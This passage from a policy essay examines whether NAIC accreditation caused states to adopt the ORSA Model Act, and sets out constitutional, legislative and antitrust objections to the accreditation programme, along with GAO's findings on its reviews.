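The cases suggest that the examination rule has worked mainly as a threat. States took it seriously enough to raise it with their legislators, as Washington did, and by August 2001 the NAIC had accredited 47 states. But in their accounts of New York, Vermont and Tennessee, GAO and Randall do not identify an insurer that paid for a duplicate examination because its home state was unaccredited. Steven Foster, an NAIC president, said he was not sure "sanction" was the right word, and stressed that states imposed the consequences themselves.

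A large state has more power to resist but also more to lose. In 2024 New York ranked second among the states by total premiums and first by number of domestic insurers, according to the NAIC's *State Insurance Regulation* (2025). Its market gives it leverage, because insurers from other states want to sell there and would suffer if New York retaliated. But its many domestic insurers are the companies the examination rule is meant to hurt.

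New York's long period without accreditation suggests either that the leverage mattered more or that its insurers suffered little, but one case cannot show which. Vermont shows that a small state can also hold out if it is important in a particular line of business and has an industry willing to go to court. A small state without either would have fewer ways to resist, though it might also have fewer insurers licensed elsewhere to complain.

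New York's experience may understate what a state would lose by refusing now. In early 1994 about a third of the states were unaccredited, so other departments had reason to make the exception work, and the federal reinsurance provision did not yet exist. A state that refused today would be the only one, and rules in every other state would restrict reliance on its examinations. Its insurers could also lose credit for reinsurance. All 50 states appeared on the NAIC's accredited lists in 2018, 2023 and 2026, so the combined effect of these losses remains largely untested.

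## Whether accreditation made states adopt the ORSA Model Act

Nearly every state now requires large insurers to carry out an ORSA. Accreditation probably explains why the last dozen or so states acted when they did, but it is a weaker explanation for the first states, which passed their laws years before the accreditation requirement took effect. The evidence is the dates of the laws, the reasons states gave for passing them, and the spread of other NAIC models, some of which never became accreditation standards.

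### Three meanings of uniformity

"Uniform adoption" of a model law can mean three things:

1. every state has enacted something on the subject;
2. the states' laws have the same content;
3. regulators apply those laws in the same way.

A count of adopting states measures only enactment. In *Implementation of Model #505* (2021), a map of state action on the ORSA Model Act, the NAIC warned that it was not showing whether a state's law contained all the model's elements or met the accreditation standards. Accreditation reviews do test a law's content, but only against the elements the NAIC considers significant, so a state can pass with a law that differs from its neighbour's. The ORSA guidelines for reviewing how departments apply the law mainly concern how quickly they read the reports.

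### When states adopted the law

The NAIC voted in November 2011 to introduce an ORSA and adopted the guidance manual in March 2012, according to NAIC (2023). A committee approved the text of the model law on 6 September 2012, and the full membership adopted it six days later. The NAIC expected every jurisdiction to pass legislation before 2015, when insurers would file their first reports.

Most states missed that date. The table groups states by the year in the NAIC's autumn 2021 chart of state ORSA laws. The years for three states come from their own codes: Vermont Statutes' *Contents of ORSA summary report* (2013), Revised Code of Washington's *Risk Management and Solvency Assessment* (2023) and Utah LexGraph's *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Act* (2017). The last column gives the states that acted in each year as a share of those in the table that had not acted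 before then.

| Year | States | Number | Running total | Share of remaining states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | California, Iowa, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont | 5 | 5 | 11% |
| 2014 | Delaware, Illinois, Indiana, Kentucky, Minnesota, Nebraska, New Jersey, New York, Ohio, Tennessee | 10 | 15 | 26% |
| 2015 | Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut, Georgia, Kansas, Louisiana, Michigan, Missouri, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Oklahoma, Oregon, Texas, Washington | 15 | 30 | 52% |
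| 2016 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Florida, Hawaii | 5 | 35 | 36% |
| 2017 | Idaho, Maryland, Massachusetts, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, South Dakota, Utah | 8 | 43 | 89% |
| 2018–2020 | None | 0 | 43 | 0% |
| 2021 | New Mexico | 1 | 44 | 100% |

The adoption year is uncertain for the other six states: Maine, New Hampshire, Virginia, West Virginia, Wisconsin and Wyoming. Maine and New Hampshire were probably early. A course description, Academy of Insurance's *A Board's Guide to the NAICs Own Risk and Solvency Assessment Guidance* (2020), lists them and the five 2013 states as the first seven to enact the law. The NAIC's chart is less clear about Maine, which it lists as having adopted only portions of the model, with the years 1969 and 2017.

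Most of the other four had probably acted by early 2017. Maryland's Department of Legislative Services reported then that 38 other states had adopted the model in full and two in part (*Insurance*, 2017). The table shows 35 states at the end of 2016. Massachusetts brought the count to 36 when it adopted the law on 11 January 2017 (Glovsky and Primps, *A New Kid On The Block For Massachusetts Insurers*, 2017). Maine and New Hampshire would bring it to 38, leaving about two of the 40 to find among the uncertain states or the other states that adopted early in 2017.

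The jump in 2015 partly reflects legislative calendars. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, and all four enacted the law that year.

If the NAIC followed its ordinary timetable, it took comments on the proposed ORSA standard during 2014 and held its final votes in the fall of 2015. The five states that acted in 2013 (seven counting Maine and New Hampshire) therefore did so before the comment period began. They may have expected the model to become a standard, but nothing yet obliged them to act. Another 25 states legislated in 2014 and 2015, while the NAIC was deciding, and thirteen more did so in 2016 and 2017, after the decision and before the deadline.

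The clearest sign that the deadline mattered is the increase in adoptions in 2017, the final year. Of the 14 states in the table without a law at the start of 2016, five passed one that year. Eight of the remaining nine did so in 2017. General enthusiasm for the ORSA would not easily explain the increase, since it should have faded by then.

When the accreditation standard took effect on 1 January 2018, between 43 and 49 states had some form of ORSA law. The District of Columbia adopted one in 2019, Puerto Rico in 2020, and New Mexico, the last state, in 2021.

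The NAIC's chart shows no ORSA activity in American Samoa, Guam or the Northern Mariana Islands, the only NAIC members that GAO did not count as accredited in March 2026. This is consistent with accreditation driving adoption, but these territories also have small insurance markets and may have no insurer big enough to file an ORSA, so they would have had little reason to legislate anyway.

The record also shows why accounts of the law's adoption disagree. AuditDSS, a vendor of compliance software, describes the model as "adopted by all 50 states and DC" because of an accreditation requirement effective 1 January 2018. That was not true on that date, because New Mexico and the District of Columbia had not acted. It may be true now if a regulation and a partial adoption both count. The NAIC's 2023 page refers only to "a majority of states", which is correct but understates the total. The same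 page estimates how many reports regulators will receive "once all states have adopted" the model, so that passage was probably written before the page's date. The page also gives 2017 as the year the model became a standard, whereas *Own Risk Solvency Assessment (ORSA)*, from the mutual insurers' trade group NAMIC, gives 1 January 2018 as the deadline for states to enact it.

### How similar the laws are

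Colorado's law, *Senate Bill 16-029*, stays close to the model, with the same premium thresholds, yearly assessment, signed summary report and confidentiality rules. An insurer that files late without good cause pays $200 a day, up to $25,000. Maryland chose the same thresholds and penalties. New Mexico's *Senate Bill 105* (2017) had the same thresholds but would have charged $1,000 a day, up to $100,000.

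States also differ over which insurers the law covers. The NAIC's text leaves out insurers that are political subdivisions of a state, but Colorado's law includes one kind. Maryland's law also covers health maintenance organisations, dental plans and nonprofit health plans. For health maintenance organisations, accreditation requires only capital rules, so Maryland went further than it had to.

New York moved furthest from the model. In January 2014, its insurance department proposed adopting ORSA requirements by regulation instead of statute, according to National Law Review (2014). The proposal omitted the model's confidentiality provisions and the procedures under which one "lead state" coordinates the review of a whole insurance group. The rule now in force, New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Enterprise risk management*, also requires insurers, including some that do not belong to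 a holding company group, to set up a formal enterprise risk management function. According to the NAIC's chart, New York has adopted only part of the model, yet the accreditation committee voted to reaccredit the state in 2024.

New Mexico also used a regulation. Its superintendent of insurance used existing powers to issue *Risk Management and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment* (2021), which took effect on 1 August 2021. In practice the committee seems to accept a regulation, since New York and New Mexico are both accredited, even though the wording of standard 20 suggests that a state needs legislation. A department with broad enough powers can therefore satisfy the standard without new legislation.

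State laws that refer to the NAIC's guidance manual stay aligned. Colorado's law and *West Virginia Code §33-40B* both incorporate the manual by reference, including later versions. The NAIC revised the manual in 2017 and 2022 and drafted further changes in 2025. In states with this clause, each revision changes insurers' duties on the same day.

There is much less public evidence about how regulators apply the laws. Commissioners have considerable discretion. Colorado's commissioner, for example, can waive the requirement for an insurer above the threshold and impose it on an insurer below the threshold that is in financial trouble. The NAIC's 2025 draft (NAIC 2025) clarified that the lead state may ask for a group's international premiums to check whether the group is exempt. It also clarified when an insurer that has grown past the threshold must file its first report. Both changes suggest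 that regulators or insurers had interpreted the earlier manual differently.

The reports should differ, because each insurer decides how to assess its own risks. The NAIC's 2023 page describes no set method, and the NAIC expects the contents to vary by company. Accreditation has led nearly all states to adopt the act, with fairly uniform content. But because the reports are confidential, outsiders cannot verify that states apply it uniformly, for example by responding alike to the same weakness.

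### The reasons states gave

Colorado's legislature stated its reason in the title of its ORSA bill, which describes the changes as "necessary to maintain accreditation with the National Association of Insurance Commissioners" and the new ORSA law as "substantially similar to the NAIC model", which is the accreditation test. The bill also let the commissioner issue subpoenas and examine witnesses when an insurer defies an order, which the title calls a required NAIC provision. Colorado evidently used one bill to close its accreditation gaps. It became law on 18 March 2016, more than 21 months before the deadline.

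Maryland's insurance department requested the state's 2017 bill. The legislature's analysts explained that Maryland had to adopt the model for the department to remain "a qualifying examination agency that other jurisdictions can rely on", which refers to the examination rule. Nobody had introduced an earlier version of the bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2018, the same day as the accreditation standard. The department expected only one Maryland insurer to file a report.

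Both statements support the view that accreditation caused adoption, but each accompanied a bill that an insurance department wanted or had to defend. Commissioners had written the model themselves through the NAIC. A commissioner who wanted the law for its own sake would still mention accreditation, because legislators might care more about the state's insurers than about risk management reports. If the warning persuaded Maryland legislators to vote for a law they would otherwise have ignored, accreditation worked, whether or not other states would really have re-examined Maryland's insurers.

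Other states also drafted bills to meet the accreditation test. Alabama Legislature's *SB45*, a 2014 bill, aimed to make state law "substantially similar" to three NAIC models, on insurers' capital, health organisations' capital, and insurers controlled by an agent or broker. Although "substantially similar" is the NAIC's own phrase, the bill is weaker evidence than Colorado's title because its summary of purpose doesn't mention accreditation and it didn't cover the ORSA, which Alabama enacted two years later.

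New Mexico is harder to fit into this account. A legislator introduced its ORSA bill in 2017, in time for the deadline, but the NAIC's chart cites only the regulation of August 2021, so the bill probably failed. The state therefore seems to have gone about three years and seven months past the deadline without the required law, yet it was on the NAIC's accredited lists in 2018 and 2023. The committee may have accepted a corrective plan, which it can do privately. The delay shows that the deadline was not absolute, but the requirement did not lapse, and the state's insurance department eventually met it without the legislature.

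### How other NAIC models spread

If accreditation influences adoption, more states should adopt models that become accreditation standards than models that do not, and states should act as the deadline approaches. The NAIC's Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Model Act is a useful comparison because the NAIC adopted it in 2014 and made it an accreditation standard from 1 January 2020, in each case two years after the ORSA Model Act. It requires an insurer or insurance group to send regulators a confidential description of its governance by 1 June each year.

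The table shows when eight states and the District of Columbia adopted the governance act and the ORSA law. The governance act years come from NAIC's *Corporate Governance Annual Disclosure Model Act* (2022). These are the first nine jurisdictions in alphabetical order, excluding American Samoa, which has neither law.

| Jurisdiction | ORSA law | Governance disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alabama | 2016 | 2019 |
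| Alaska | 2015 | 2019 |
| Arizona | 2016 | 2019 |
| Arkansas | 2015 | 2019 |
| California | 2013 | 2015 |
| Colorado | 2016 | 2019 |
| Connecticut | 2015 | 2016 |
| Delaware | 2014 | 2017 |
| District of Columbia | 2019 | 2022 |
| Standard took effect | January 2018 | January 2020 |

Five of the eight states didn't adopt the governance act until 2019, the last year before its accreditation standard took effect. All eight had adopted the ORSA law at least a year before they needed to. States had a little over five years to adopt each law, so something besides the deadline was encouraging them to move faster on the ORSA. The governance act, which a few states adopted early and many adopted just before the deadline, looks more like what accreditation produces by itself.

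The NAIC has not made the Insurance Data Security Model Law of 2017 an accreditation standard, so the law shows how states can respond without a deadline. It requires insurers, agents and brokers to maintain security programmes that protect customers' information. Eleven states had laws in line with it by October 2020, according to the *State Data Security Framework Survey* (2020) by CIAB, the trade association for commercial insurance brokers. Maryland and New York had written their own rules. Maryland switched to a law that follows the NAIC's model in April 2022, and Kentucky adopted one the same month, according to National Law Review (2022).

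By spring 2024 the number of states with some version of the data security law had risen to at least 17, with Hawaii, Illinois, Iowa and Maine among the additions, according to NAIC's *Insurance Data Security Model Law* (2024). Indiana and Iowa had enacted only portions, and Florida, Georgia, Idaho and Kansas had taken no action more than six years after the NAIC adopted the model. Of the ten states from Florida to Louisiana in alphabetical order, six had at least part of the data security law, while all ten had passed an ORSA law within little more than five years of the NAIC adopting the ORSA model.

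This comparison suggests that accreditation increased adoption, but the two laws differ in other ways. The data security law covers many more businesses, including agents and not just large insurance groups, so it probably met more resistance. Some states may also have thought their general data breach laws were enough. Without these differences, the gap in adoption would likely be smaller.

The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin on artificial intelligence spread faster than either law in its first year. It tells insurers how regulators expect them to govern their use of AI under existing insurance law, and a commissioner can issue it without a vote in the legislature. At least 17 states and the District of Columbia did so between February 2024 and February 2025, according to *States with NAIC AI Model*, a list by the newsletter Byte Back. Only five to seven states enacted the ORSA Model Act in the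 first 15 months after the NAIC adopted it. Commissioners who help write a model are evidently willing to use it, and the delay comes mostly from the legislatures. But a bulletin is easier to issue partly because it adds less to the law, so it isn't an equal substitute for a statute.

Federal law set the deadline for the 2019 reinsurance revisions. The revisions changed when an insurer can take credit for reinsurance from a company in a "reciprocal jurisdiction", such as the European Union. They put into state law the terms of an international agreement that can preempt state reinsurance rules. Federal officials had 60 months, ending on 1 September 2022, to decide which state laws the agreement preempted. The NAIC began enforcing the matching accreditation standard four months later, on 1 January 2023.

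A legislature that refused the reinsurance revisions therefore risked losing its own rule to federal preemption four months before the NAIC would enforce anything. Refusal would not have preserved the old law, so even a legislator who resented the NAIC had little reason to refuse. The threat was also more targeted than the federal takeover that states feared in the early 1990s, because preemption would affect only a state whose law was inconsistent. Quick and uniform adoption of these revisions would therefore be poor evidence of the power of accreditation.

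### Other reasons to adopt the ORSA law

The NAIC created the model act partly to gain European recognition of US regulation. The EU was preparing Solvency II, a system of insurance supervision that includes an ORSA. The NAIC believed its model act would help make US regulation equivalent to the European rules, according to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *NAIC Adopts ORSA Model Act* (2012). Equivalence would matter to insurance groups that operate on both sides of the Atlantic, because a regulator that recognises foreign supervision has less need to duplicate it. But when PropertyCasualty360 (2012) covered the subject that October, the talks were unfinished and no foreign regulator had agreed to accept a US ORSA report. American regulators were already willing to accept a European group's report if it covered the US business.

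Hopes of European recognition probably influenced the NAIC and perhaps some of the states that acted between 2013 and 2015, but they can't explain much of the rush in 2017. The benefit would go mainly to international groups, most of which have no particular tie to Idaho or South Dakota. European officials also had little reason to refuse recognition just because one small state was late, so a single legislature could leave the work to the others. Neither Colorado's bill nor the analysis of Maryland's mentions Solvency II.

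International reviews may have added some pressure. The International Monetary Fund periodically assesses US financial supervision, including insurance, against international standards. A missing ORSA requirement would have counted against the country, so the NAIC had a reason to want one. Maryland's analysts told legislators that the ORSA was "recognized globally as a regulatory best practice". But as with European recognition, a poor review would embarrass the United States as a whole, so the last few states had little reason to hurry. These reviews might explain the NAIC's timing and the arguments commissioners made in their own states, but they probably led to few enactments by themselves.

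Insurers' attitudes explain more about the content of the laws than about their number. NAMIC did not oppose adoption in a state if its law met four conditions:

- the law followed the model's wording;
- it kept both premium thresholds;
- it kept the confidentiality protections without significant change;
- it let each company describe its risk management in its own way, with no required format.

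Two other trade groups supported the confidentiality provisions, according to Mondaq. A legislator who wanted lower thresholds or public reports would thus have to overcome opposition that copying the model could avoid. The model's thresholds and confidentiality provisions pushed states towards the same text even where accreditation would have allowed more variation.

The industry's agreement not to oppose ORSA laws did not mean that insurers were asking for them. An insurer that operates in many states gains from similar laws, since Colorado and Maryland both accept a substantially similar report that the insurer has already given another regulator. But an insurer whose home state has no ORSA law may not have to prepare a report at all. Large insurers therefore had good reason to want the laws to match once they existed, and much less reason to lobby states that had not adopted one. The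 industry's position made adoption easier almost everywhere, but it doesn't explain why a state such as New Mexico would adopt a law at all.

The high thresholds also made the act easier to pass in states where it affected few companies and cost the government almost nothing. Insurers file roughly 300 reports a year, about 200 of them for whole groups. That averages six per state, but many go to a few departments, so the rest average fewer. Maryland's department expected one report and planned to handle it within its existing budget.

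A bill that affects one company is also easy to neglect, because legislatures have limited time and few people press for it. Maryland's legislators had little to gain from the single report their department expected, so the department's warning about accreditation better explains why they passed the law, and why they did so in 2017. Thresholds can explain the lack of resistance across the states, but not when each state passed the law.

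If the nine states in the table still without the law at the start of 2017 had acted at the previous year's rate, about three would have passed it before the accreditation deadline. Eight did, so the deadline may have added five enactments. This rough estimate is probably too low, because the approaching requirement would already have influenced some states in 2016 and earlier.

The data security law gives a higher estimate, that accreditation led about 20 states to adopt the ORSA law. Six of the ten states alphabetically from Florida to Louisiana enacted some version of the data security law without an accreditation deadline. If the ORSA law had spread at that rate nationally, about 30 states would have it instead of nearly 50. The estimate of 20 is probably too high, because the data security law covers far more companies and was harder to pass. Both estimates use small groups of states,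 so a few states deciding differently would change them.

On these figures, accreditation caused between five and twenty states to adopt an ORSA law, and it probably led some others to act sooner. That only partly supports the first premise of the argument for copying accreditation. The NAIC used accreditation to get the remaining states to adopt a law that perhaps 30 states would have passed anyway. The law was inexpensive and kept insurers' filings confidential, the NAIC's own members had drafted it, and insurers had agreed not to fight it.

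## Objections to accreditation: who makes the law, and whether supervision improves

Accreditation led some legislatures to pass a law they would probably have ignored otherwise. Critics object to that influence because the NAIC is a private association and can later change parts of the law by amending its own manuals. They also argue that a state can enact every required statute and still supervise its insurers badly.

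### Schwarcz's constitutional argument

Every state constitution gives the power to make laws to the legislature, and courts limit how far a legislature may hand that power to anyone else. Lawyers call this the non-delegation doctrine. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, used it to make the most detailed legal case against the NAIC's role. Schwarcz (2018), in *Is U.S. Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?*, argued in five steps:

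1. The NAIC is a private body.
2. State insurance codes adopt its manuals in whatever form they later take, so the NAIC changes the law whenever it amends one.
3. The procedural rules that bind government agencies do not bind the NAIC, and no court or independent agency routinely reviews its amendments.
4. Accreditation keeps legislatures from taking the power back.
5. The arrangement therefore violates the separation-of-powers and non-delegation rules in state constitutions.

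Federal courts almost never strike down a law on these grounds, but state courts sometimes do. Schwarcz's article in the Connecticut Insurance Law Journal cites a survey of 1,075 non-delegation cases from 1940 to 2015. State courts decided 85 percent of the cases, and challengers won 16 percent of those, compared with 3 percent in federal courts. Schwarcz argued that most of these delegations raise serious problems under most states' rules, but he did not claim to settle the matter for every state, because both the manuals and the constitutional tests vary.

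### Whether the NAIC is private

The NAIC is a Delaware non-profit corporation and is not subject to public-records or open-meetings laws. Its members' dues supply only about 2 percent of its budget. Defenders usually reply that its members are public officials who answer to a governor or to voters in their home states. Courts sometimes disregard a body's corporate form. In 2015 the US Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as public because the federal government owns nearly all its stock, appoints most of its board and supervises its work.

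Schwarcz answered that each state's constitution protects that state's own people, so what matters is how much that state controls the NAIC. Each commissioner has one of 56 votes, and the committee that amends a manual may include nobody from the state. If Minnesota let an Iowa agency write its laws, Minnesotans could not hold the agency to account, even though it is public. This is a good answer, and it makes the NAIC's "private" label less important, because the problem is that the people writing the rule are mostly not answerable to the people it binds.

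Birny Birnbaum, a consumer advocate whose participation the NAIC funds, told PropertyCasualty360 in 2007 that the association presents itself to Congress and the courts as a group of government officials, but claims to be a non-profit when people ask it to meet in the open.

### Whether legislatures agreed to the manuals

Legislatures did vote to refer to the manuals. Schwarcz objects to laws that adopt later versions of a document unseen, but not to laws that adopt an existing version, because legislators could have read it.

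The clearest example concerns reserves, the money a life insurer must set aside for future claims. In 2009 the NAIC revised its model law on reserves to refer to a new Valuation Manual, but it did not adopt the manual until December 2012. Many states enacted the law in between, and so adopted a manual that did not yet exist. By August 2017 the manual ran to 295 pages, and the NAIC had made more than fifty amendments in three years. According to Schwarcz, when the NAIC rewrote its accounting manual in the 1990s, adding over 1,000 pages, it deliberately kept the old title so that existing state laws would incorporate the new text. Commissioners then sent insurers bulletins explaining the change. The accounting manual costs about $500 to read.

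The reserves law does put some limits on the NAIC. The manual could take effect only after a supermajority of NAIC members approved it and a supermajority of jurisdictions enacted the law. Amendments also need a supermajority, and a commissioner can depart from the manual by regulation.

The ORSA Model Act places weaker limits on the NAIC. It does not specify what the guidance manual should contain or how the NAIC should amend it. In 2017 the NAIC put one of its groups in charge of updates, with no requirement that the full membership approve them. But the ORSA manual lets each insurer choose its own methods, so the NAIC has decided much less through it than through the Valuation Manual.

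Schwarcz suspected that regulators would use the ORSA manual to introduce a standard method for calculating a group's capital without a vote in any legislature. Instead, they took the slower route of revising a model law and following the full accreditation timetable. This shows only that the NAIC held back on a controversial subject, not that it lacked the power Schwarcz described.

NAIC defends the manuals as technical guidance that helps regulators and insurers apply state laws consistently, which keeps down costs for policyholders. Eric Cioppa, Maine's insurance superintendent, went further at a meeting with state legislators in July 2017. He said the material was only guidance, that regulators could not base enforcement on it, and that each state could decide how to treat it. The R Street Institute, a think tank that wants to curb the NAIC's power, reported his remarks in *NCOIL, NAIC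 on collision course over delegation authority*. Cioppa's claim is hard to reconcile with state codes that require insurers to follow the latest accounting manual.

### Who checks the NAIC's work

The NAIC generally publishes drafts, takes comments and meets in public. Schwarcz replied that these are its own policies, which it could drop at any time, whereas a state agency that skips a required hearing can lose in court.

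State commissioners can also reject parts of a manual, either by writing a regulation that changes a rule for every insurer or by letting a single insurer depart from it. Schwarcz thought this check too weak to matter, because a change to the manual takes effect unless a commissioner rejects it through formal rulemaking, which departments almost never do. The Regulatory Review's *Is Insurance Regulation Unconstitutional?* reports his view that most departments lack the resources to monitor everything the manuals cover.

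He contrasted this with accounting for US companies, where a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), writes the rules and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can overrule it. The commission has no seat on the board. In insurance, the officials who might overrule the NAIC also sit on the committees that write the manuals, so they would be reviewing their own work. The NAIC's defenders have no good answer to this, since more hearings or comments would not add an independent reviewer.

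### Whether a legislature can take the power back

In September 2017 two officials of New Mexico's insurance department urged legislators to pass the ORSA law. They warned that losing accreditation would be a "national embarrassment" and that insurers might leave the state after "costly and disruptive examinations", taking jobs and tax revenue with them. Schwarcz quoted the presentation as an example of the pressure he objects to.

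The outcome fits his account less well. The pressure apparently did not get the legislature to act, but the department later imposed the requirement anyway by issuing the ORSA rules itself. Someone worried about democratic control might reasonably prefer a reluctant vote by the legislature to a rule adopted without one.

Two other states have limited automatic updating. A 2018 Indiana law, which Schwarcz called a partial exception, made all the state's references to NAIC documents refer to the 2017 editions. The commissioner may still apply later versions but must report them to the legislature. In Texas, a law that took effect in 1993 requires the legislature to approve NAIC models before the department can enforce them, and the department generally adopts updates through its own rulemaking, according to *State Based Insurance Regulation in Texas*, a paper by TALHI, an association of Texas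 life and health insurers.

Indiana and Texas were both still accredited in 2026, so a legislature can take back some control without losing accreditation, though neither state took back much. Indiana leaves the decision with a commissioner who belongs to the NAIC. The Texas department exempts three rules, on the annual statement, the accounting manual and capital requirements, which it calls "evergreen" because they change whenever the NAIC's versions do.

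In a summary of his article, Schwarcz wrote that no insurer would base itself in a state without accreditation. That claim seems too strong, because New York spent sixteen and a half years outside the programme with no recorded exodus of insurers. The federal reinsurance provision has since made it harder for a state to leave, but not impossible. Schwarcz's conclusion does not depend entirely on this claim, because the lack of independent review would remain even if states could leave easily.

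### What the courts have decided

State courts have ruled on similar arrangements in other fields. Schwarcz discussed four cases that show how they reason.

| Case | What the law relied on | Result | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (New Mexico, 1996) | The American Medical Association's latest guides for rating injured workers | Upheld | The guides served medical purposes, and a judge still decided each claim |
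| *Central Power & Light v. Sharp* (Texas appeals court, 1996) | FASB's accounting rules, used to calculate a tax | Upheld | FASB did not write the rules for the tax, and taxpayers could contest their bills before a state official |
| *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (Texas, 1997) | A foundation run by farmers, which controlled a pest programme | Struck down | The farmers had a private interest, and state oversight was patchy |
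| *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (Pennsylvania, 2017) | The same medical guides as in New Mexico | Struck down | The legislature set no standards for future editions and required no procedure for writing them |

The NAIC's manuals fall between these cases. They are harder to defend than the medical guides in *Madrid*, because the NAIC writes them to regulate insurers, while doctors would use the guides even if no compensation law mentioned them. But commissioners keep some discretion, much as the judge did in New Mexico, which makes the manuals easier to defend. Colorado's commissioner, for example, can exempt an insurer from the ORSA.

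Pennsylvania looks like the most promising state for a challenger. Its insurance code refers to the latest versions of NAIC documents, and its highest court said in *Protz* that a private body's good behaviour cannot make a law constitutional if the law gives that body too much power. But the court did not hold that every delegation to a private body is invalid, so a challenger would need to show that the insurance laws set too few limits. The reserves law might survive even if the ORSA law did not, because it includes voting rules.

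No court seems to have ruled on the question directly. R Street Institute's *At NCOIL, state lawmakers look to claw back power from NAIC* reported in March 2017 that no one had ever tried such a case over insurance regulation, and Schwarcz cited none the following year. Insurers are the most likely challengers, but they have reasons not to sue. Uniform manuals save them money, and they can ask their home state's commissioner for an exemption instead.

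A successful challenge would do less damage than the title of Schwarcz's article implies. A court could strike out only the references to future versions and leave the statutes in force with the manuals as they stood at enactment. Legislatures could then adopt new editions themselves or let their insurance departments do so by regulation. States would lose some speed and uniformity, so Schwarcz preferred an interstate compact that would create an independent public body to review the NAIC's amendments.

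That remedy has become less certain since he wrote. He supported it with a 2018 federal trial court ruling in *Amica v. Wertz*, a dispute about an existing insurance compact. The compact's standards let a life insurer refuse to pay if the policyholder died by suicide within two years, but a Colorado statute allowed only one year. In 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court held that the legislature could not let the compact's commission override a state statute. A body that only reviewed manuals might avoid this problem, because it would not need to override any statute. But states can no longer assume that a compact fixes a faulty delegation.

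### The state legislators' objections

Legislators have made a more political version of the argument through their association, the National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL). In March 2007 its president-elect, Rhode Island representative Brian Kennedy, told the accreditation committee that the programme was encroaching on legislatures, PropertyCasualty360 reported. He objected to the Insurance Receivership Model Act, which covers how a state takes over a failed insurer, and to amendments to the Model Audit Rule, which required insurers to review their internal financial controls and barred them from hiring their auditors as consultants.

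The regulators had already conceded that states would have to approve the audit amendments, which would not take effect automatically through existing references to the rule. But the Model Audit Rule was an accreditation standard, so it was unclear whether a state could reject the amendments and stay accredited. Joseph Torti, Rhode Island's insurance commissioner, said he hoped to ease Kennedy's concerns but that the NAIC had no immediate plans to change the process.

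The dispute continued in May, when NCOIL's president, Michigan senator Alan Sanborn, wrote a letter challenging a claim by the NAIC's president, Walter Bell, that a model takes five years to become a standard. Sanborn said states had one year to consider it. Bell was counting the whole timetable and Sanborn only the exposure period. Legislatures also have the two years before a standard takes effect, which is reasonable time to pass a bill, but by then the decision to adopt the standard has been made. State legislators have no vote on that decision, so they had better grounds to complain about their lack of influence than about the time allowed.

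Kennedy also accused commissioners of holding too many closed meetings. He argued that officials remain bound by their own states' open-meetings laws when they travel to an NAIC event. Bell replied that the NAIC had a liberal open-meetings policy and the right to close sessions when necessary. The NAIC declined to comment on Sanborn's letter about accreditation.

Later that year, *A Study on State Authority* (Schacht, Foudree and Zimmerman 2007), written for NCOIL's research foundation, similarly complained that accreditation gave the NAIC oversight of state regulators "without legislative direction or oversight". The history supports this complaint, since the NAIC designed the programme in response to Congress, not at the request of any state legislature.

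NCOIL is also a rival of the NAIC and has its own interests. In 2017 it was due to consider a model law that would require state insurance departments to help fund NCOIL. A model without accreditation behind it can fail even when legislators help to write it. By 2007 no state had enacted a model law on insurers' market conduct that NCOIL wrote jointly with the NAIC.

The debate has since widened beyond solvency. In 2020 NCOIL objected to the NAIC's work on how regulators review insurers' pricing. Ken Cooley, a California legislator, said discussions of new approaches "must run through 50 state capitals", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawmakers Rebuke Regulators On Rate Review Technology*. Insurers' trade groups supported NCOIL. Insurers seem to want uniform rules on some subjects and legislative control on others, depending on which rules they expect to get.

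### The antitrust argument

Other critics have called accreditation an illegal boycott, in which commissioners agree to burden the insurers of any state that refuses their terms. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law, but not boycotts.

The antitrust argument is weaker than the constitutional one. Legislatures put the examination rule into state law, and the Supreme Court held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that federal antitrust law does not forbid what a state does as a sovereign. Commissioners do not compete to sell anything, and an insurer that faces extra examinations can still sell policies. The argument would be stronger if commissioners privately agreed, without statutory authority, to deny licences to insurers from unaccredited states.

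### What GAO found when it checked the reviews

None of this would matter as much if accreditation reliably produced good supervision. GAO's early reviews found that it did not. In 1992 GAO told Congress that the programme had encouraged states to adopt the NAIC's standards but was "not yet a credible mechanism" for showing that a department regulated insurers adequately. It gave three reasons:

- the standards were general, and review teams interpreted them permissively;
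- the teams' paperwork did not consistently support their decisions;
- reviewers paid too little attention to how well a department did its job.

A year later GAO looked at ten states accredited in 1992. The paperwork had improved somewhat, but all three problems remained. Fogel reported that the NAIC had accredited states with weak legal powers and weak practices.

By 2001 GAO judged that the programme had improved and was helping states strengthen their supervision, but the Frankel fraud exposed remaining gaps. According to GAO, weak regulation in five states had let the fraud ruin seven insurers. Tennessee and Mississippi were both accredited during the thefts. Some of the looted companies operated for years with no assets, and the accreditation reviews missed many of the weaknesses that made this possible.

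The design of the reviews helps explain the failure. A team relies partly on the department's own list of troubled insurers, which won't include a company whose fraud the department has not noticed. Reviewers can check how a department handled the problems it found more easily than they can find the ones it missed.

GAO recommended that reviewers look more closely at how departments license new insurers and approve changes of ownership, give solvency more weight in their scores, and spend longer where they find problems. Licensing and ownership decisions did not count towards accreditation until more than twenty years later. The NAIC has also changed its reviews in other ways, so GAO's findings from 2001 are poor evidence of how well the reviews work today. But the findings do show that a state can have the required laws and a favourable review while its regulators overlook a large fraud.

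Uniformity can also spread a mistake. Schacht and colleagues quoted the law professor Spencer Kimball, who argued in 1970 that having many regulators allows experiments and confines the damage when one of them is incompetent. His argument is less true of solvency, since guaranty funds pass part of the cost of one state's failure to insurers in the others, but it applies to the content of the rules. Nearly every state uses the same Valuation Manual, so an error in it would affect all of them at once. Schwarcz pointed out that the manual lets life insurers calculate reserves with their own models, and that a similar approach to capital requirements had proved disastrous in the 2008 financial crisis.

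### Captive reinsurance

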